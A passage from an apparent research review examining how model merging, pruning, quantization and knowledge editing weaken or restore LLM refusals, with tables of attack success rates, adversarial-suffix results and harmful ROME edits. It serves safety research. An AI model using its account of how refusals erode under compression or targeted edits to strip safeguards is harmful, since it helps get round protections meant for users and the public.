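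Small average gains like these can hide broken replies. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) merged models to fit different human preferences, using 16 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They used task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES to blend models and to extrapolate, which means moving the weights past one model, away from another. Merging could make the text break down in places even when overall performance seemed to improve.

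Earlier, *Rewarded soups* (2023) reported more reassuring results. Blends of two summarization models wrote grammatical summaries, and their perplexity fell between those of the two original models. But those models were closely related and shared one narrow task, and average perplexity can easily miss a few bad passages. If a safety filter labels the broken replies as safe, part of an apparent repair could be a loss of ability.

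### Does a successful repair show where safety is?

When adding a safety vector restores refusals, it shows that weight changes roughly add up near the aligned model. A change that increased refusals in the original also increases them in a nearby fine-tuned version, although this didn't hold for the medical model in the study by Wu and colleagues. The repair doesn't show that the vector is where the model keeps its safety.

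Restored refusals don't show that the vector contains only safety. Zhou and colleagues believe that safety vectors also contain a component that suppresses general ability. Their results on Llama-3.1 fit this, since the part of the vector that LSSF kept didn't reduce accuracy as much as the full vector did. It is a stronger claim that the kept part contains only safety, and good scores on topic classification are weak evidence for it, especially as Ponkshe and colleagues found no subspace specific to safety.

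These results also don't show that safety occupies few weights. After full fine-tuning, RESTA's vector can change every weight in the model, so its success doesn't show how many of those changes were needed. LED-Merging picks out particular weights, but Model Stock did nearly as well in the same tests without trying to find them. Model Stock chooses a merge using only the geometry of the models' weights. Its merge of chat and coding models answered 17.3% of HarmBench requests, compared with 14.8% for LED-Merging and 38.0% for task arithmetic.

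A repair can work even when it is applied to a different part of the model from the damage. SPECTRA amplifies what one layer already adds to the refusal direction, mainly when the input resembles a harmful request. In a Gemma-2-9B model fine-tuned on finance, it cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 21% to zero and of finance-related ones from 71.8% to 7.0%. Chhabra and colleagues then examined the layer they were repairing in a medical Llama 2 model. Its contribution to refusal had fallen by about a quarter, but almost none of the fall came from changes in its own weights. Earlier layers were sending it a weaker signal, and the repair compensated for that.

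Refusals can also return without any change to the weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that starting each reply with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. A fixed phrase contains no information about which requests are harmful, so these models must still have been able to recognize many harmful requests. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the link between recognizing a request as harmful and beginning to refuse it.

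Showing that an equally large repair fails when made in the wrong place would be better evidence of where safety is stored. Djuhera and colleagues came close to this when they chose which layers to repair by how far fine-tuning had moved them, instead of by the cosine test. On Llama-3.1-8B, harmful replies fell only to 17.4%, compared with 8.8% for the usual method, so the choice of layers matters. But GSM8K accuracy also dropped to 42.1%, far below the model's 73.8% before any fine-tuning. The alternative repair damaged the model's general ability, so it is a poor control for where safety is stored.

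## Does refusal survive pruning and quantization?

Refusal mostly survives quantization to 8 or 4 bits, although some 4-bit models refuse noticeably more or less often than the originals. Pruning half of a model's weights is riskier. The damage depends on which weights are removed, and many pruning methods choose them using text that has little to do with safety.

### How pruning methods choose weights

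Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. It needs no data, but it can delete a small weight that matters because it multiplies a large activation. A method called Wanda therefore gives each weight this score:

|weight| × activation size

To get the activation size, Wanda squares the activations that the weight multiplies, sums the squares over all tokens in the calibration data, and takes the square root. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights feeding each output and leaves the rest unchanged.

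SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones. Suppose an output is 0.5 × a + 0.8 × b, and the activations a and b are almost always equal. SparseGPT can delete the weight of 0.5 and raise the other to about 1.3, which hardly changes the output. Wanda would delete the same weight but leave the other at 0.8, so the output would shrink by more than a third.

Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, give SparseGPT's score as:

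weight² / [(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

Here X contains the calibration activations, with one row per input and one column per token. I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, and jj picks out the entry for the input that the weight multiplies. If the inputs are uncorrelated and λ is negligible, the score equals Wanda's score squared, so both methods rank the weights in the same order. If other inputs carry similar information, the score is lower, because the remaining weights can compensate.

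Pruning a model with SparseGPT or Wanda takes little time compared with training it. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that SparseGPT can remove 50–60% of the weights from models with about 175 billion weights in under 4.5 hours. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports that pruning Llama-3.1-8B took about four minutes with SparseGPT and 41 seconds with Wanda.

### Scattered and structured pruning

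These methods usually delete individual weights scattered across each matrix, which researchers call unstructured pruning. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. A compromise, 2:4 pruning, deletes two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern some Nvidia chips can use to compute faster.

Setting scattered weights to zero often does little to make a model smaller or faster. Rath and Maliakkal found that Mistral-7B took up 14.50 GB both before and after pruning and ran no faster on Apple hardware, because standard file formats store a zero like any other number. On Nvidia hardware, von Rad and colleagues found that deleting half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B in a scattered pattern raised its speed by only 2%, while 2:4 pruning raised it by 72%. Quantization to 4 bits cut the model's size from 15.0 GB to 5.4 GB. Partly for this reason, ordinary users are much more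 likely to run a quantized model than a pruned one. Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies (Kaya, 2026, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*).

### Why the calibration data matters

Suppose Wanda has to remove one of two weights, 0.5 and 0.8, and the activations they multiply differ between general text and harmful requests:

| | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.8 | Weight removed |
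|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size on general text | 1 | 2 | |
| Wanda score on general text | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Activation size on harmful requests | 4 | 1 | |
| Wanda score on harmful requests | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the model needs the weight of 0.5 to refuse, pruning calibrated on general text deletes it. Perplexity on general text, the usual quality check, may barely change, so it wouldn't reveal the loss. Magnitude pruning would delete the same weight whatever the data.

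Calibration data can have a large effect. It is usually web text, which probably contains few refusals and little step-by-step mathematics. When von Rad and colleagues replaced it with maths and science questions, a Llama-3.1-8B model pruned with SparseGPT scored 55.0% on GSM8K instead of 36.9%. The unpruned model scored 76.8%.

### Refusals after removing half the weights

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether calibration data has a similar effect on refusals. They removed half the weights from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For Wanda, they used either general instructions, with safety-related ones filtered out, or harmful requests paired with refusals. They then sent each model 100 AdvBench requests and counted a reply as an answer if it contained no refusal phrase:

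| | Plain requests answered | With adversarial suffixes | With altered word sampling, in the normal chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, unpruned | 16% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 2, Wanda with safety data | 17% | 13% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2, Wanda with general data | 17% | 24% | 2.2% |
| Llama 2, magnitude pruning | 60% | 35% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3, unpruned | 1% | 1% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3, Wanda with safety data | 1% | 4% | 7.0% |
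| Llama 3, Wanda with general data | 4% | 13% | 11.2% |

Adversarial suffixes are strings added to a request to get around refusals. Chhabra and Khalili left out magnitude pruning for Llama 3 because it damaged the model's general ability too much.

Wanda hardly changed Llama 2's response to plain requests, but with general calibration data it made the model much more vulnerable to adversarial suffixes. Testing only plain requests would have missed this. Calibrating with safety data instead seems to have prevented most of the damage. With 100 prompts, the rise from 9% to 13% could easily be chance, but a rise to 24% is much harder to explain by chance.

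The advantage of safety data may be smaller on unfamiliar requests. The calibration and test requests both came from AdvBench, which is so repetitive that the two sets probably contained near-duplicates.

Magnitude pruning raised the share of plain requests the model answered from 16% to 60%, but these requests lacked the markers that normally surround a user's message. That is probably why even the unpruned model answered more of them than of the requests with adversarial suffixes. With the markers in place, the magnitude-pruned model answered only 1% of requests, even though the researchers altered how it sampled words to make refusals less likely. After pruning, the model could still refuse in the format it had learned from safety training, but it refused less reliably in an unfamiliar one.

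Some of the 60% may also be broken text, which phrase matching counts as an answer. The magnitude-pruned model averaged about 54% on five tests of general ability, compared with 61% for the model pruned with Wanda using general data.

### Did pruning move the refusal direction?

Chhabra and Khalili then looked for a refusal direction in each compressed model. They computed a candidate at every layer and several token positions, and chose the one that most strongly controlled refusal. In every model, a single direction still controlled refusal, as Arditi and colleagues had found in uncompressed models.

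Pruning often changed which candidate worked best, while quantization never did:

| | Llama 2: similarity to the original direction | Llama 2: source position | Llama 3: similarity to the original direction | Llama 3: source position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, safety data | 0.35 | Moved | 0.73 | Moved |
| Wanda, general data | 0.54 | Moved | 0.90 | Same |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.34 | Moved | – | – |
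| AWQ quantization | 0.996 | Same | 0.994 | Same |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.996 | Same | 0.990 | Same |

The source position is the layer and token the chosen direction came from. Chhabra and Khalili argue that the shift in direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones.

This evidence is only a weak correlation. The paper reports attack rates for the pruned models but not for the quantized ones, so its data can't show that models with an unchanged direction stayed safer. The Wanda models show the opposite pattern. In both Llama models, safety data moved the direction further than general data did but preserved refusals better.

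The similarity scores are also hard to interpret, because directions from different layers or tokens can differ even within one unchanged model. If two candidate directions were almost equally effective, a small change could switch which one was selected and produce a low similarity score, even though refusal still worked much as before.

Strengthening the original refusal direction in one layer of the pruned models lowered most of the attack success rates, in one case by 41% of its previous value. This shows that the original direction still has some influence. But the same boost might increase refusals even in a model whose refusal direction had never moved, so the result doesn't show that the movement made the pruned models easier to attack.

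### Averages can hide lost refusals

Von Rad and colleagues compared pruning and quantization on newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their safety score averages three results, each relative to the original model: resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of plain requests for misuse, and correct handling of harmless requests that sound dangerous. After scattered pruning, Llama scored about 100% and Qwen scored 77–78%.

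The refusal rates for misuse give a different picture:

| | Llama: safety score | Llama: misuse refused | Qwen: safety score | Qwen: misuse refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 87.0% | 100 | 91.0% |
| Wanda, scattered | 100.7 | 77.9% | 76.7 | 85.9% |
| SparseGPT, scattered | 100.9 | 80.1% | 78.3 | 81.9% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 95.7 | 59.5% | 89.3 | 83.8% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 99.1 | 68.3% | 92.3 | 79.4% |
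| AWQ, 4-bit | 98.0 | 87.1% | 93.1 | 89.4% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 84.4 | 88.7% | 86.8 | 87.9% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 101.9 | 87.3% | 96.3 | 89.6% |

All the pruned models in the table have lost half their weights. With 2:4 Wanda pruning, Llama's refusals of misuse fell by 27 points, but its safety score fell by only 4% because the score's other two components improved. One of those components rises when a model refuses fewer harmless requests, so a model that refuses fewer requests of every kind can lose points on misuse and gain them back on harmless requests.

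The jailbreak component is also the least reliable. When von Rad and colleagues checked a sample of its automatic labels, people agreed with only 8 of 13, compared with all 13 for misuse. Three of the four pruned Llama models scored exactly 90.97% on the jailbreak component, and both Qwen models with scattered pruning scored exactly 35.00%, so some of these figures may be errors.

Von Rad and colleagues found no correlation between a compressed model's overall performance and its safety score. The advice not to infer safety from performance is sensible, but the misuse results suggest a closer link between the two than the combined score does. For the four pruned Llama models, refusals fell in the same order as general knowledge. That fits the hypothesis that safety is entangled with ability. It could also mean that the more heavily damaged models produced more broken text, as happened in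 *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

There is less evidence on structured pruning. The study included two versions of Llama that Nvidia had pruned and then retrained, one with half the layers removed and the other with every layer narrowed. They kept 92–95% of the original's knowledge score but refused only about 36% of misuse requests. The retraining might have caused the loss of refusals, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of pruning.

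### Toxicity and bias

In *Beyond Perplexity*, an early study of other harms, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) pruned Llama 2 base models and instruction-tuned versions, removing 10% to 60% of the weights. Toxicity scores often fell as pruning increased, but mainly because the models stopped writing fluent English and the automatic classifiers treated the resulting text as harmless. Bias on multiple-choice questions stayed the same or rose. Quantization changed toxicity scores and bias much less than pruning did. These models had little of the safety training that later chat models receive, so the study is more useful as a warning about automatic scoring than as evidence about refusal.

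More recent results on bias conflict. The table extends the Mistral-7B result described earlier, giving the share of stereotyped answers for all three chat models that Rath and Maliakkal pruned with Wanda:

| | Unpruned | 50% of weights removed | 70% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

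They conclude that pruning methods which preserve more of a model's ability are more dangerous, because the damage is harder to notice. At 50% sparsity, only the results for Mistral support this. Wanda left the other two models' bias almost unchanged, while magnitude pruning raised Phi's share of stereotyped answers to about a third.

The results at 70% look more like guessing than new prejudice. Gemma chose "unknown" 34% of the time and the stereotyped answer 33% of the time, each close to the one-third expected from guessing. Its perplexity had also risen more than sevenfold.

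Rath and Maliakkal report that 47–59% of previously unbiased questions developed new bias at this level. They asked each question five times and counted it as biased if any answer was stereotyped. A model guessing at random each time would give at least one stereotyped answer on 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, of the questions, so their figures could arise without any systematic preference for stereotypes. The figures also aren't a fair basis for calling pruning nearly three times as disruptive as quantization, because few people would use a model this badly damaged. At 50%, the figures were 1.3% for Gemma, 7.9% for Phi and 41.1% for Mistral.

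Proskurina and colleagues tried to prevent bias during pruning. Their method gives SparseGPT pairs of sentences that differ in the social group they mention. It then penalizes changes to the difference between a layer's outputs for the two sentences, so that pruning is less likely to widen a gap between groups. They tested it on questions whose correct answer was "not stated". For Qwen-2.5-7B, the shares of correct answers on two tests were:

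| Weights removed | UnQover: SparseGPT | UnQover: bias-aware | BBQ: SparseGPT | BBQ: bias-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 73.2% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| 25%, scattered | 72.4% | 73.4% | 86.8% | 86.6% |
| 50%, scattered | 78.4% | 80.4% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 50%, in a 2:4 pattern | 28.5% | 24.9% | 64.1% | 66.7% |

The bias-aware method usually helped a little, but it made the UnQover result worse under 2:4 pruning. It helped much more on Llama-3.1-8B with a quarter of the weights removed, where UnQover accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 35.6% for ordinary SparseGPT. The unpruned Llama scored 30.1%, so ordinary SparseGPT also improved accuracy on this test. On BBQ, though, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.1%.

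The amount of pruning explains some of the disagreement between studies, because models' answers tend to get closer to random guesses as more weights are removed. But Qwen's UnQover results differ by 50 points between two ways of removing half the weights, so the pattern of removal matters too. The calibration data also matters. Proskurina and colleagues had calibrated on short sentences about stereotypes, with a vocabulary of only about 4,000 tokens. Adding 256 ordinary conversations raised the bias-aware 2:4 model's UnQover score from 24.9% to 47.3% and its general knowledge score from 48.2% to 54.2%.

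The results also depend on the test, since pruning could improve Llama's score on UnQover and worsen its score on BBQ. Broken text explains the falling toxicity scores in the 2024 study. But none of this explains why Mistral became much more biased at 50% sparsity while Gemma and Phi did not. Rath and Maliakkal used the same method, data and scoring for all three, so the difference probably comes from the models.

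### Quantization and random word choice

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine chat models at their original 16-bit precision and at 8 and 4 bits. They ran each version at six settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word. Six judge models scored about 322,000 replies.

Quantization to 4 bits left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clearest increase was in SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal used a different quantization method for 8 bits than for 4 bits, so the study doesn't separate the effect of precision from that of the method.

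Higher temperatures made individual decisions much less stable. At a temperature of 1, a measure of how often decisions flipped reached 53% in the most vulnerable case, although average attack success changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature didn't systematically worsen each other's effects.

Other audits have found larger effects. Kaya describes one by Kadadekar (2026) in which AWQ, GPTQ and very low-precision versions changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while the popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M never changed them by more than 3 points.

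### Why do studies of quantization disagree?

Rounding moves every weight by a small amount. It could weaken refusals simply because any disturbance of that size does, or the particular pattern of rounding errors could matter. Kaya tested this on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In one test, the model had to continue a harmful reply that already began compliantly. In the other, it received 400 jailbreak prompts and began its own reply. The table shows how 4-bit quantization changed the percentage of requests that each model fulfilled:

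| | Reply already begun | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only the 6.2-point rise and the 10.3-point fall were statistically significant. When Kaya labeled replies by hand, the rise was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. This figure was higher because the judge model had missed many harmful replies that were cut off early. The 4-bit version of Llama improved, but it also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

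Kaya then added shuffled rounding errors or random noise, the same size as the real errors, to the original weights. These moved the results by several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed their effect, and scaling them changed the effect roughly in proportion. With half the real error, Llama fulfilled 5.8 points fewer jailbreak requests, although its ability to predict ordinary text had hardly changed.

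So the direction in which rounding moves the weights matters more than how far it moves them, as Ilharco and colleagues found for task vectors and toxicity. This could explain much of the disagreement between audits, because each combination of model and format produces its own pattern of errors. In Kaya's tests, AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not in Llama, and Q4_K_M affected neither model.

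Shifts along the refusal direction didn't predict these changes. The real rounding errors moved activations along it in both affected models, but activations also moved along it in versions whose behaviour stayed the same. This is another reason to doubt that such a shift explains the damage from pruning.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Larger models generally keep more of their ability after compression. When von Rad and colleagues removed half the weights with Wanda, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.3% to 4.8% for a Qwen reasoning model with 0.6 billion weights, but only from 93.0% to 85.9% for a DeepSeek reasoning model with 70 billion. Quantizing the DeepSeek model to 4 bits with AWQ instead lowered its accuracy only to 92.3%. If refusal depends on general competence, it should also survive better in larger models, but the researchers didn't test these models' safety.

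*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested refusals in larger models under a different kind of quantization, which rounds the stored activations for earlier tokens (the KV cache) and leaves the weights unchanged. The study covered eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Refusals began to collapse at 6 bits in Qwen models but only at 2 bits in Gemma, so no single precision was safe for every model. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

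## Does editing facts in a model weaken its safety?

It can, but the damage depends on the content and number of edits. In one study, a single edit that inserted a harmful answer roughly doubled a model's unsafe answers on the same topic. Single harmless edits have caused much smaller increases, while hundreds of edits in a row can break a model. Some safety tests give a broken model about the same score as a working one, so part of the early evidence on editing is a poor guide to safety.

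### How an edit changes the weights

Most of the methods in these studies use an approach called locate-then-edit. They first look for the layers that matter most for recalling a fact, then compute a change to the second weight matrix in each of those layers' feed-forward blocks. The methods treat this matrix as a store of keys and values. The key is the list of activations that enters the matrix when the model processes the subject of the fact, such as "Tim Cook". The value is the list that comes out, which helps later layers produce the answer, such as "Apple". To change the fact, the method alters the matrix so that the same key gives a different value.

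ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, changes one fact at a time in one layer. If W is the matrix, k is the key and v is the new value, then:

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The first bracket is the gap between the value we want and the one the matrix gives now. C is the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of ordinary text, so it records which inputs are usually large and which tend to vary together. Multiplying by its inverse makes the change act more on inputs that ordinary text uses less. Many changes to W would give the right value for this key, and ROME uses the one that disturbs the matrix's outputs on ordinary text the least, on average. The change has rank one, which gives the method its name.

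Suppose W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it leaves every key unchanged. The key is (2, 1) and the new value is (2, 5), so the gap is (0, 4). In ordinary text, the squares of the two inputs average 4 and 1, and their product averages 0. Then C⁻¹k is (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1), and kᵀC⁻¹k is 2×0.5 + 1×1 = 2. ROME adds 4 × (0.5, 1) / 2 = (1, 2) to the second row and nothing to the first. The new rows are (1, 0) and (1, 3), and the key (2, 1) now gives (2, 5).

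MEMIT makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, give its formula for one layer as:

change = RKᵀ(KKᵀ + λC)⁻¹

K has one column for each edited key, and R has the matching gaps. A larger constant λ changes the model's behavior on ordinary text less, but it also makes the new facts weaker. For a single fact, the formula gives ROME's change multiplied by kᵀC⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k + λ). In the example, λ = 2 would halve the change, so the key would give (2, 3) instead of (2, 5).

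AlphaEdit adds a projection, P, to protect chosen knowledge:

change = RKᵀP(AP + βI)⁻¹

A is the sum of kkᵀ over the current and earlier edits, and β is a small constant. To build P, the method collects the keys of knowledge it should preserve and finds the directions in which those keys have almost no component. P restricts the edit to these directions. If the preserved keys have no component in them at all, the edit can't change those keys' values.

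In the example, suppose the preserved knowledge uses only the first input. AlphaEdit can then use only the second, so with β close to zero it adds 4 to the last weight, making the rows (1, 0) and (0, 5). The two methods affect other keys differently:

| Key | Value before the edit | After ROME | After AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the edited fact | (2, 1) | (2, 5) | (2, 5) |
| (1, 0), preserved knowledge | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
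| (2, −1), other knowledge | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −5) |

AlphaEdit preserves the output for the preserved key but changes the output for the last key, which ROME happens to leave unchanged. The edited matrix processes every prompt, including harmful requests, so an edit about a chief executive could affect refusals if its key overlaps with the keys for those requests. AlphaEdit protects refusals only as far as the preserved sample covers them, much as the calibration data limits what pruning protects. In a real model, the preserved keys also have at least a small component in every direction, so the projection is approximate and each edit slightly changes their outputs.

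Merging can also undo AlphaEdit's protection. Sugawara and Okada split 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among ten separate editors and combined the results with a merging rule designed for MEMIT. Up to 14% of the merged change, measured by its size, fell outside the directions that AlphaEdit allows, although each editor's own change had stayed almost entirely inside them. Edit success fell from 97.1% to 79.7%, and accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 64.4% to 60.2%. A plain average would have kept the protection, because an average of changes that all avoid certain directions also avoids them, but it would have diluted each edit. Their own merging rule fixed most of the problem. They tested factual knowledge but not refusals.

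### Edits with harmful content

People can misuse knowledge editing to put harmful content into a model. In an early study of such edits, *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make a single edit to Llama-2-7B-Chat, then asked it other harmful questions and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The study is sometimes hard to interpret because its summary describes the edits as accurate information. The answers they inserted may have been correct, but they were also harmful, so the study doesn't test what happens when someone corrects an ordinary fact.

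Averaged over six sensitive topics, the share of unethical answers rose from 28.5% to 58.7% on the topic of the edit. On other topics it rose only from 31.4% to 33.8%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed within about a quarter of a point of its original 46.9%, so the edit hadn't badly damaged the model's general knowledge. The edit seems to have taught the model to answer a certain kind of question while leaving its tendency to refuse others mostly intact.

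The effect varied between models. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, Hazra and colleagues report that the overall share of unethical replies rose only from 30.0% to 32.8%. Although 13.5% of replies went from ethical to unethical, many others changed in the opposite direction. Counting only the changes towards harm makes any disturbance look like a loss of safety. Each topic had only 41 to 83 questions, so the averages are more reliable than the results for single topics.

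### Edits with harmless content

The same group tested harmless edits more directly a few months later. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, put together a set of about 40 edits called NoIntentEdit. The questions and answers are harmless, but many concern sensitive subjects such as hate speech, conspiracies and racism. The researchers again used ROME to make one edit at a time to Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also tried a repair method, which gives its name to the paper. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered:

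| Test set | Before the edit | After a harmless edit | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 19.8% | 25.2% | 6.0% |
| DangerousQA | 8.5% | 13.5% | 4.0% |
| HarmfulQA | 24.0% | 25.2% | 1.1% |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.6% | 38.4% | 2.1% |
| HEx-PHI | 42.4% | 43.6% | 7.0% |

All five rates rose, by 1.2 to 6.9 points. On AdvBench, the count rose from 103 of the 520 requests to 131. With two independent samples, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. On DangerousQA, which has 200 requests, the count rose from 17 to 27, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 11% of the time. Comparing the replies prompt by prompt would be more informative. The fact that all five rates rose makes a real effect more likely, but the effect looks modest.

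These results also don't show how often an ordinary edit weakens refusals. The edits were chosen to show how harmless content could compromise safety, so they aren't a random sample of facts people might want to update. A useful comparison would include edits about sports teams or football managers, along with random weight changes of the same size. If those raised the rates just as much, the sensitive subject matter wouldn't be the cause.

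The unedited model already answered far more AdvBench requests than one might expect from a Llama 2 chat model. The prompts may have lacked the usual chat markers, as in the tests by Chhabra and Khalili. If so, the missing markers had already weakened refusals before the edit, and an edit might have less effect on refusals in normal use.

The repair first subtracts a vector representing harmful behaviour, related to the safety vectors described earlier, from the edited layer and the layers next to it. Then, while the model is running, it shifts the model's activations towards those of safe replies. The repaired model was much safer than the model had been before the edit. Over-refusal was unchanged, at 16.1% of the harmless requests in one test. The result on NicheHazardQA is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had used the questions in that set to make the harm vector.

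Yes-or-no tests might miss other side effects of harmless edits. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) used ROME to make ten edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The edits changed mundane facts, such as the year a missile entered service or the city where someone died. The researchers then gave the original and edited models the same prompts and compared the responses.

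The comparison was mostly automatic. One language model read a sample of replies to related prompts and proposed a description of how the two models differed. A second language model then scored how well new replies fitted the description, without being told which model had written each one. A description passed if these scores separated the two models better than chance, after a correction for the large number of descriptions tested.

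On prompts about personality and values, an average of 41 out of 135 descriptions passed, compared with 37 out of 50 and 13 out of 15 on two other sets of prompts. The differences between the models' scores were moderate. For a random pair of replies, one from each model, the scores would give the right order about 63% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A summary of the descriptions that passed listed three main changes. The edited model often drifted to unrelated subjects, especially the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. It tended to turn ordinary prompts into assessments, with rating scales and disclaimers. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception and more often endorsed dominance. A standard test, which compares the probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to the values questions, had shown almost no change.

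The political drift probably came from the edits, because one of them had changed a place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania. The ethical drift is less certain. Pope and colleagues validated whole descriptions, which usually combined several differences, but not the individual themes in the summary. A description that mentions both Albania and a tolerance of deception could pass because of Albania alone. The number of descriptions that passed also fell by about half when they used a different language model to score the replies.

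The edited model also appears to have been a base model, as the researchers describe it, so this experiment can't show that editing weakens safety training. It does show that ten edits with near-perfect success on the target facts can change what a model writes about unrelated subjects. The usual check for unwanted effects had detected some of this, since answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same only 80% of the time.

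### When many edits break the model

An influential early study drew a stronger conclusion. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, edited Llama 2 and Mistral models repeatedly and concluded that even a few dozen edits can compromise safety. Their safety tests were TruthfulQA, which has 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which they used to test whether a model could tell hateful statements from harmless ones. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after a series of ROME edits:

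| Number of edits | Knowledge (MMLU) | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2% | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| 20 | 44.2% | 29.1% | 48.7% |
| 50 | 27.0% | 25.0% | 49.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 29.7% | 51.4% |

After 20 edits, the changes in the two safety scores were small enough to be due to chance. After 50, the model had lost 5 points on TruthfulQA, but it had also lost 18 on MMLU, so the damage was general. After 100, it could hardly answer any knowledge questions, yet its safety scores had almost returned to their starting values. Li and colleagues noticed that many methods scored better after 100 edits and suggested that the edits had severely disrupted the model's knowledge.

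A more specific explanation is that the researchers scored the tests in different ways. For MMLU, the model had to write an answer, and after 100 ROME edits the Llama 2 model no longer produced usable text. For TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the listed answers. A model that can't write a sentence still gives one of those answers the highest probability, so it gets a score.

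The ToxiGen results for broken models support this explanation. The same two scores, 43.3% and 56.7%, recur across different models and editing methods. They add up to 100%, as we would expect if some broken models labelled every statement hateful and others labelled every statement harmless. The four unedited models scored between 42.5% and 51.8%, so a model that gave the same answer to every statement could score 56.7% and look safer than any of them.

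Some of the published figures may also be wrong. For the Llama 2 base model, the safety scores for ROME and another method, PMET, are within 0.01 points of each other after 10, 20, 50 and 100 edits. Such close agreement is hard to believe, because after 100 edits ROME had destroyed the model's MMLU score while PMET had left it intact.

Neither of these tests includes harmful requests, so they don't measure refusal and can't support the claim that dozens of edits weaken safety training. The study provides much stronger evidence that repeated editing can destroy a model. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models replied to every prompt with random characters or nothing. One older method had the same effect on Llama 2 within ten edits. A model in this state can't give useful instructions, although the keyword scoring discussed earlier could count its garbled replies as successful attacks.

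Collapse remains a problem with newer methods and models. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits in sequence to two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Three of the five combinations of model and method fell to about the level of guessing on MMLU:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 24.3% |
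| AlphaEdit | 27.5% | Not tested |
| LoRA, aggressively tuned | 61.0% | 21.3% |

The unedited Qwen model scored 62.75%. Anand used the published settings for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, except that both methods estimated C from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which might have contributed to the collapses. The edits still succeeded 100% of the time and the standard check on neighbouring facts looked normal, so neither check revealed the collapses.

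AlphaEdit's failure is notable because the method was designed to prevent damage to other knowledge. Anand doesn't establish why it failed, but one possible cause is that its projection is approximate, so small errors can add up over many edits.

### Damage that knowledge tests miss

Anand's main experiment looked for harm in models that hadn't collapsed. Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer, and the documents may contradict what the model remembers. Anand tested how editing affects the choice between the two, using 174 facts that the edits to the Qwen model hadn't touched. For each fact, the model saw a passage that either agreed with its memory or contradicted it, and Anand calculated:

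trust in the document = log P(alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer)

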